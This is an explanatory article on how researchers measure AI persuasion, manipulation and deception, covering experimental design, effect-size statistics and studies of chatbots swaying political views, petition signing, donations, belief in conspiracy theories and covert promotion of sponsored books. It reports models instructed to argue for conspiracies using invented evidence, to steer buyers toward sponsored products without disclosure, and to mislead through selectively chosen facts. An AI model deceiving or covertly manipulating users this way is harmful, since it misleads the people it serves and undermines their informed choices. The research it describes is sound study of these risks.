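# How AI persuasion and influence are measured on real platforms and in search

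## What AI influence means and which quantities a study can estimate

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about universal basic income moved opinion of the policy by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of everyday use of a chatbot that argued covertly moved it by about 1 point.

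Researchers who study AI influence try to measure how much AI systems change what people believe and do. These systems include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the AI-written summaries above search results, the ranking algorithms behind social media feeds, and automated accounts that pose as people. Most evidence on persuasion comes from survey experiments, which are randomised studies where recruited participants encounter the AI inside a questionnaire. Outside a questionnaire, nobody has to talk to the chatbot or read the summary, so how often people encounter the AI matters as much as how convincing it is. Measuring the two usually takes different kinds of study.

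### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and deception

Influence is any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour that an AI system causes, whether or not anybody intended it. For example, a search summary that gives the wrong voter registration deadline influences a reader who misses the election because of it. Persuasion is influence through communication meant to change someone's mind, and it can be honest or dishonest. Deception is influence through false claims or through hiding who is speaking or why. A chatbot that recommends a mattress without disclosing that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation deceives its user, even if everything it says about the mattress is true.

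Under this definition, the wrong deadline is also deception, which may seem harsh for an innocent error. But requiring an intent to mislead would mean deciding whether a language model has intentions. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) avoid that question by counting any inducement of false beliefs as deception. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems whose falsehoods vary with rewards or instructions.

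The meaning of "manipulation" is contested, though part of the disagreement is only about labels. Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" for both rational argument and manipulation, whereas Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Jones and Bergen prefer the broader definition because a chatbot instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix rational argument with manipulation, and some tactics, such as citing only the facts that favour one side, fall in between.

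Philosophers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three families of theories. The first defines manipulation as hidden influence, which leaves out obvious tactics such as nagging and guilt trips that most people would call manipulative. The second defines it as trickery into a faulty belief or emotion, which also leaves out nagging. The third defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging but leaves out lies told without pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that experts often use a version of the first definition, under which the person being influenced is not fully aware of what is happening. A chatbot that openly badgers its user would not be manipulative under that definition but would be under the third, so a count of "manipulative" messages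 is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the coders used.

The choice matters less for the size of an effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies measured how often the company's Gemini 3 Pro model used manipulative cues and, separately, how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how much participants changed. The paper calls the model's effect on participants "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy, because one conversation can contain both kinds of appeal and researchers cannot tell from the participant's change which kind worked.

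### Receiving a message and accepting it

To be influenced by a message, a person must first receive it, meaning come across it and take it in, and then accept it. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion on these two steps in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Magazinnik's lecture slides for *Introduction to the American Political Process* set out two of the theory's axioms, which have opposing effects. People who are more engaged with an issue receive more messages about it, but people also resist arguments that conflict with their leanings if they know enough to notice the conflict. The people easiest to reach with political messages are therefore often the hardest to persuade. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller traced the two-step idea to older work and judged the core model still sound, but conceded that he had overrated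 the importance of the opinions the book explained.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and pointed out that almost all existing studies had measured only acceptance. In their own survey experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. To measure reception, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, only 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages.

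Acceptance has since gone up. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), three of the same researchers, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the models are now more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a better argument cannot persuade someone who never opens the conversation.

Reception is also why two measures of AI content need separate names. Prevalence is the share of pages, posts or videos in a defined set that are AI-generated. Exposure is the AI-generated content that people saw or heard. Prevalence can rise steeply while exposure barely changes if most of the new pages have hardly any readers.

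### An invented group of 1,000 people

The two steps combine in a simple piece of accounting:

average effect on everyone = share reached × average effect on those reached

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot whose owner has told it to argue for free buses whenever a conversation touches on transport. Over two months, 200 of them have such a conversation, and support for free buses among those 200 ends up 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, which is 20 extra supporters. The share reached is 0.20, so the average effect on the whole group is 0.20 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

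This calculation holds only if the other 800 people are unaffected. If the 200 talk to their neighbours, the true total is larger. The second number must also be the effect on the people the chatbot actually reaches, in the form in which it reaches them. Suppose a survey experiment made all 1,000 people discuss buses at length and found an average effect of 15 points. Multiplying 0.20 by 15 gives 3 points, when the true figure is 2. The estimate is too high because people who bring up transport unprompted may already have firm views and may hear only a passing remark.

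In real life nobody can see what the 200 would have thought otherwise, but a researcher can compare randomly assigned groups. The researcher picks 500 of the 1,000 people by lot and gives them the chatbot with the bus instruction, and gives the other 500 an ordinary version. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. After two months, 210 people in the first group (42%) and 200 in the second (40%) support free buses. The difference of 2 percentage points is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between people assigned to a treatment and those not assigned to it, whether or not they received it. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide for researchers, describes it as the effect of giving someone the opportunity to receive treatment.

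Only 100 of the 500 people with the modified chatbot heard its case for free buses. Comparing them with the 400 who did not would overstate the chatbot's effect, because people who chat about transport were keener on free buses to begin with. Suppose 60 of the 100 support free buses and 150 of the 400 do, a difference of 22.5 percentage points (60% against 37.5%). If 50 of the 100 would have supported free buses anyway, the chatbot's real effect on them was 10 points. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* warns against this comparison because those who end up without the treatment are unlikely to be a random subset.

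The complier effect recovers the 10 points without that mistake. It is the estimated effect on people who received the treatment because of their assignment. To calculate it, divide the intent-to-treat effect by the difference assignment made to the share of people reached, which gives 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10. This calculation assumes that the modified chatbot changes opinions only through the bus conversations. If the bus instruction also made the chatbot more irritating, and the irritation put people off buses, the result would be wrong.

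All these figures are in percentage points, which here measure the change in the share of people who support the policy. Many studies instead ask people for a rating and report the effect in standard deviations (SD), which express its size relative to how much people's ratings vary. If the 1,000 people rate free buses from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, a 5-point rise among those reached is 0.2 SD, and the 1-point rise across everyone is 0.04 SD. Researchers can use standard deviations to compare results from questionnaires with different scales. They can't convert them into percentage points at a fixed rate, because the change in the share depends on how many people were already close to switching. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same chatbot conversations raised an index of three immigration questions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and raised the share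 who agreed with one of those questions by about 13 percentage points, which sounds like a much bigger effect.

The result also depends on luck, because another draw of 500 names would have given a slightly different answer. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, constructed so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. The interval for 42% against 40%, with 500 people on each side, runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the experiment cannot distinguish a useful effect from no effect or a small backlash. The interval for the complier effect is five times as wide, from about −20 to +40. Narrowing the first interval to one point either side would take about 37,000 people in total, or fewer if the researcher had asked everyone's opinion beforehand and adjusted for it. If all 500 had discussed buses and moved by 10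 points, the interval would run from about 4 to 16, and the same sample would have been large enough. This is much of the reason researchers make participants talk to the chatbot.

### Clicks, attitudes, beliefs and actions

A study must also specify which outcome it measures, because results for one outcome often fail to carry over to another. Clicks are the easiest to collect, but they show only what someone chose to open, not what the person made of it. A reader who stops at an AI summary may be satisfied, misled or bored. Ratings of how persuasive a message seems are also a poor substitute for measuring opinion change. Chen and colleagues criticised OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed the risk from its o1 model, since earlier research had found that they rarely track real changes of opinion.

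A factual belief, such as whether a conspiracy took place, can be right or wrong, unlike an attitude, such as support for free buses. Beliefs can also change without changing what people pass on. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Their arguments against it also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote, but their arguments for it had little effect on the posts.

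Taking a political action requires something of a person, if only a name and an email address. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both attitudes and actions in 14,779 British adults. In the second of their two experiments, conversations with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. One likely reason is that attitudes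 moved mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

Donating money is a stronger test of persuasion than signing a petition. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Votes are even further removed from stated opinions. Zaller's 2012 essay cites evidence that American partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate.

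### What each kind of study can observe

Few studies measure both the share of people reached and the effect of the message. Researchers often take the two numbers from different sources and multiply them, and the result is less reliable the more the sources differ in the people studied or the version of the message. A field experiment can measure both at once, because it randomises what people get while they use a product or platform as they ordinarily would, but its estimates have the wide intervals described above. An audit systematically tests what a system outputs and does not measure people's reactions. A browsing panel is a group of volunteers who let researchers log the pages they visit.

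| Kind of study | What researchers observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Changes in beliefs, attitudes or actions among people who had to meet the AI | How many people would meet it by choice |
| Audit | The answers or results a system gives to chosen queries | Who sees them, and how anyone reacts |
| Browsing panel | The pages and AI answers that volunteers load in daily life | Activity outside the logging software, and what the volunteers would have done without the AI |
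| Field experiment | The effect of assignment during ordinary use and, with good logs, the share reached | Other products, topics and periods, and small effects unless the sample is very large |
| Observation of a platform | Posts, views and clicks on a large scale | What would have happened anyway, and opinions that nobody posts |

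## Measuring the effect of a persuasive conversation in a controlled experiment

In the standard survey experiment on AI persuasion, researchers recruit participants, ask their opinion on an issue, randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a control group, and ask their opinion again. Some researchers ask once more weeks or months later. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions after the conversation, adjusted for participants' initial opinions.

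Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for 2 to 10 turns, and rated the statement again. The paper reports effects in percentage points, which here means points on the agreement scale. An effect of 10 means the average rating rose by 10 points, not that 10% of participants changed sides.

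### Choices in the design

Most of these studies recruit through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. Researchers can get thousands of participants there within days, but the participants are not a random sample of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their 2025 results to match the UK census on age, sex and education and found much the same effects. Reweighting on those traits can't correct for other differences between people who sign up to answer surveys and people who don't.

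Asking people's opinion before the conversation makes the estimate far more precise. If the answers before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer cuts the number of participants needed by 64%. The first answer also shows who disagreed at the start. But participants who see the same question twice, with an argument in between, can easily work out what the study is about.

The control group needs something to do while the treatment group has the persuasive conversation. In their comparison of seven frontier models, Chen and colleagues showed the control group a video unrelated to politics. In their 2026 petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had it chat with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. A neutral chat is the stricter control because both groups spend time typing to a chatbot, so any goodwill or boredom this causes cancels out when the groups are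 compared.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether chatbots persuade people better than what campaigns already use, by showing some participants a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, against 20.3 for the chatbots. (Unlike Hackenburg's points, these are shares of people.) On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate from their 2025 study and reweighted it to match the new participants. This gave 5.9 points for the video, against 13.6 for the chatbots. However, the chatbots could argue at greater length. They wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, several times what a speaker can say in a minute.

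Researchers also choose between testing a conversation and testing a single message. A message is cheaper to test and closer to a leaflet or a social media post. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a smaller experiment by Argyle and colleagues, in which six turns of debate did no better than one message. A three-point gap is easy to miss in a small sample, so the larger study deserves more weight. But it doesn't show that the back-and-forth itself helps, because a nine-minute conversation also contains more argument than a 200-word message.

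In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, single AI-written messages moved views of policies by 9.7 points, more than some models achieved in conversation in the 2025 study. But the two studies used different topics and participants, so comparing them can't settle whether a conversation persuades more than a single message.

### How much the topic matters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments run during real election campaigns. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the model was instructed to stay respectful and factual while tailoring its arguments to each person's stated preferences.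 The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the topic. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the US conversations moved opinion by almost 4 points in one direction and a little over 2 in the other on a 100-point scale, while those in Canada and Poland moved it by about 10. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that people sceptical of the psychedelics measure moved by nearly 15. One plausible reason is that by late 2024 most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris but much less about legalising psychedelics.

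David Rand, a senior author, says in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents also changed how they said they would vote. They were answering a survey question right after a chat, and nobody checked how they eventually voted.

An experiment on one or two topics can't show whether the model is persuasive or the audience is easily moved on those topics. Using many topics helps. The 2025 Hackenburg study covered 707 political issues, so no single issue determines its average, whereas Chen and colleagues used two.

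### What makes a model persuasive

With so many participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could vary several features at once and compare their effects. Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The difference between them was post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text.

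The researchers also post-trained models specifically for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models. It also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points.

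The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A prompt to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts to use storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values or other psychological techniques were less effective than the facts prompt, and some did worse than the basic prompt. Across the eight prompts, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded.

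The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. An automated checker, which the team tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the facts prompt. Rand said in 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* that a model pressed for more and more facts "runs out of accurate facts" and starts inventing them.

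When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect did not rise. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the cause of the persuasion. However, the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An accurate argument can also mislead by what it omits, as Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

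The advantage of the facts prompt has not held up for every model. Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction in their first experiment and found no overall gain. In their second, with 6,157 participants, switching from a plain prompt to an information prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Averaged over both prompts, Claude was the most persuasive of the four models (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the least (11.8), with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. This ranking partly reflects the prompts, since GPT-5 with the plain prompt did slightly better than Claude with either.

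To find out why, the researchers had a language model score 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. People's opinions changed more in conversations with calls to action ("sign the petition"), and GPT-5 used these calls most under the plain prompt. Named sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change. But the researchers did not assign these strategies at random, and a chatbot may suggest signing something because the person already sounds convinced.

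To test whether facts make a model more persuasive, Lin and colleagues forbade the model to use them. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, so a drop in persuasion would not prove that the facts mattered.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI models and people persuade. The four experiments collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 participants, who chatted by text with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy issues.

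The human debaters voted on which positions to argue, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a follow-up experiment and trained with a tool that showed them the AI's prompt, how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
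|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's speed was an obvious possible explanation for the result. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 51 words.

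The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by changing the instruction each day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the average so far, and p the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next day's instruction was:

words per message = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

For example, suppose 40% of the conversations are done, the replies so far average 60 words and the target is 51. The reply length in the next instruction is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words.

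With its replies slowed and shortened in this way, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Both ratings fell by roughly twice as much as their enjoyment ratings.

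This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from writing more rather than from arguing better sentence for sentence. If anything, the restricted AI needed more words than the debaters to match them, since its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for theirs. The researchers delayed the AI's replies and shortened them at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change reduced the effect more. They also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human replies. A campaigner who can paste prepared answers could close some of the gap with the unrestricted AI.

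Participants were poor judges of their partner's accuracy. The share of the partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

### Signatures and donations

Moving a slider takes almost no effort, so some experiments ask participants to do something that takes more. In the petition experiments, researchers counted participants who said they wanted to sign only if they then signed on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the campaign. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used newer models and different prompts.

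The second experiment compared eight strategies, such as stirring up emotion, planning when and how to act, and securing small commitments before larger ones. All eight increased signing, from 16.2 points for the weakest to 23.7 for the strongest, which let the model combine the others freely. Their effects on opinions about the petition ranged from almost zero to 0.25 SD. The choice of strategy seems to matter less for getting people to sign than for changing their opinions, at least when the action takes a minute or two.

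For the fourth experiment in the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked in the petition experiments.

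Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper put the ratio at nearly three. Claude persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from donors giving more. Participants gave real money, but they had only just received it, and giving up part of a £1 bonus is quite different from setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers also had to work by text, where the AI's speed is the greatest advantage.

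### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within weeks. In the 2025 Hackenburg study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained when they recontacted participants some weeks later.

The longest follow-up comes from the expert study. In September 2026 the researchers contacted its participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments responded, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus after four and a half months, and their earlier conversations with Claude or the canvassers had no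 detectable effect on how much they gave.

These results suggest that opinions revert quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of the effect vanished every month, nothing measurable would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough, though, because the studies used different models and issues. They also measured only what remains of a single conversation, so none of them shows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

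### How the design can mislead

Participants are paid for their time. In the expert study, they earned about £12 an hour, and the median conversation on a policy issue lasted 14 minutes. Money doesn't fully explain their patience, because participants in the 2025 study could stop after two turns without losing their fee and went on for seven on average. Still, they had set aside time for a survey. This probably exaggerates the AI's persuasiveness more than that of its human rivals, because the AI's lead came from long replies full of claims, and someone glancing at a phone between other tasks may not read 294 words.

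People who leave early can also distort the result. If people annoyed by the chatbot quit, those who stay look more persuaded than the whole group would have been. In the expert study, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out after meeting their partner, and the dropout rate differed between conditions in two of the four experiments. The researchers recalculated the AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about the missing people, and it stayed above zero.

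Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. A control group does little to correct for this, because only people who have heard the argument know which way their answers are supposed to move. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues reply that an effect still visible after months is hard to attribute to politeness or careless answering. This is a fair defense of the 1.9 points that survived, but it does little to show whether the 11 points that disappeared reflected real persuasion. The effect would fade whether participants had only been polite or had been persuaded and then forgotten the argument.

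The choice of topics can also inflate the measured effect. The debaters in the expert study picked its ten issues because they expected to argue them well. This favored the humans, but the AI argued the same issues, so its effect of about 13 points may be higher than it would have been on randomly chosen issues.

A survey also removes some of the attitudes people would bring to the conversation elsewhere, such as suspicion of the chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased.

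The biggest difference between these experiments and daily life is that the experiments guarantee a conversation. When Chen and colleagues offered Meta users a dollar to talk to a chatbot, hardly anyone accepted. Defenders of survey experiments usually reply that the method is meant to isolate the effect of a conversation once it takes place, not to measure whether people would start one. That effect is hard to isolate in a study of ordinary use. If a persuasive chatbot has no visible effect there, people may have ignored its arguments or never encountered them, and those two explanations call for different responses. A survey experiment can at least test the first explanation.

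A second defence is that comparisons generalise better than absolute numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which effects among paid online participants correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples, so a method that works better on Prolific should usually work better on other people who answer surveys. This inference is reasonable when only the participants change, but less safe when the model or the outcome changes. The facts prompt made most of the models more persuasive in 2025, made GPT-5 less persuasive a few months later, and was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign a petition.

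## Measuring deception: false claims, hidden aims and undisclosed advertising

A chatbot can deceive people by making false claims or by hiding its aim, and researchers score the two separately. They also have to ask whether people noticed the deception, because someone can recognize a sales pitch and still buy the product.

### False claims

To measure how often an AI makes false claims, researchers must decide what counts as a claim, which claims to check, and how wrong a claim has to be to count as false. Costello and colleagues automated the process in their experiments with chatbots that argued for or against conspiracy theories. A language model split the chatbot's replies into factual claims and kept those that were concrete enough to check and supported the chatbot's side. Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model that searches the web, then scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The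 researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

These choices affect the share of claims counted as false. Conversations in the first three experiments averaged about 35 claims, of which only 12 or 13 were concrete and relevant, and including the vague ones would probably have lowered that share. A claim that scores 45 does not count as false, although few people would call it accurate. The scorer's verdicts generally match those of professional fact-checkers, but it can misjudge an obscure true claim when its web search misses the evidence.

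Participants chose the theories themselves, and only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. The chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Change in belief after arguments for the theory (points) | Change after arguments against it (points) | False share of claims for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
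| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The experiments had no control group without persuasion, so these figures are changes from before the conversation to after it. Only the gap between arguing for and arguing against comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. That gap was 25.7 points in the first experiment. But earlier studies with the same procedure found almost no change after chats about unrelated topics, so the separate figures for each direction are probably about right.

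OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince. A study that counted only the conversations in which a model complied would miss this protection.

Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, although its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish how false claims relate to persuasiveness.

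When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them barely changed. Part of the fall came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because it began arguing against it while presenting the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. The researchers recruited participants for this test separately, so the comparison is not randomised, but the nearly unchanged effect against the theories suggests that this group was not simply harder to persuade.

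Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o used mostly true claims to raise belief in theories, most of which were false. It seems to have done this by selecting which facts to present. For example, a chatbot can describe real cases of government secrecy at length and leave out the evidence against the theory. Among the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, arguments for the theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Scoring claims one at a time cannot detect selective use of facts, so researchers also need to check the conclusion. Costello and colleagues ran the participants' theories through the same checker, which rated 91% of them false.

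The researchers also tested whether a correction could reverse the increase in belief. They told participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have used false information. A second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This result is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had heard. In daily life a correction may come weeks later or never, and whoever gives it rarely knows what the chatbot said.

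### Hidden aims

In an experiment, researchers know the AI's hidden aim because they wrote it. It is harder to work out what people would have chosen if the AI had no such aim. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) solved this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by picking the sponsored products at random.

The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five models. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest on average, and someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

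The search page listed the sponsored books first, and so did a chatbot that used neutral descriptions. Three other versions were instructed to push the sponsored books. The "hard sell" version pushed them forcefully without disclosing that it was promoting them. The labelled version pushed them just as forcefully, but participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. The subtle version was instructed to persuade without anyone noticing.

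| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Sponsored share of the books they named as favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Hard sell | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Labelled hard sell | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

The effect of persuasion is the difference from the neutral chatbot's result rather than from 20%, because listing a book first may lead some customers to choose it even without persuasion. By that measure, the hard sell added about 34 percentage points, while subtle persuasion added about 14, so hiding the persuasion reduced its effect by more than half.

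The label and warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but the confidence interval runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Such labels might therefore do nothing, or they might remove a sizeable part of the effect. The researchers ran the labelled and subtle versions two weeks after the others, with newly recruited participants, so comparisons between those versions and the hard sell are not strictly randomised.

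Fact-checking the chatbot would have revealed little of this. In the hard sell, demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. The models mostly steered people in other ways, such as writing 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its competitors and adding caveats about the competitors.

Choosing a real product is stronger evidence of influence than giving a rating, because participants had to give up the other books and expected to receive the one they picked. The hard sell nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book, but participants' confidence that their book suited them averaged 3.8 out of 5 after the hard sell and 3.9 after the search page, so ratings alone would not have revealed the steering.

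The stakes were still low. Participants did not pay for the book, and when the researchers offered them $1 instead, only 30% to 39% of each group kept it. These shares did not differ detectably between groups, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But most participants valued their book at less than a dollar, so they may simply not have cared much which one they got. People spending their own money on a laptop might be harder to steer. (The researchers could not deliver the books in the end and paid participants the price in cash, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

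After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their chosen book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. In the search group it fell by about 1 point, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### Whether people notice

Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score is the average share of named books that were sponsored, with anyone who reported no bias counted as zero. The score was roughly 17.9% (22.3% × 80.1%) for the hard sell and 9.5% for subtle persuasion.

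A participant could notice the promotion and still answer "no" to the bias question. In the labelled group, only 39.9% reported bias, even though everyone had received a warning and the promoted books carried labels. Some participants probably saw the labels but did not consider open sponsorship a bias.

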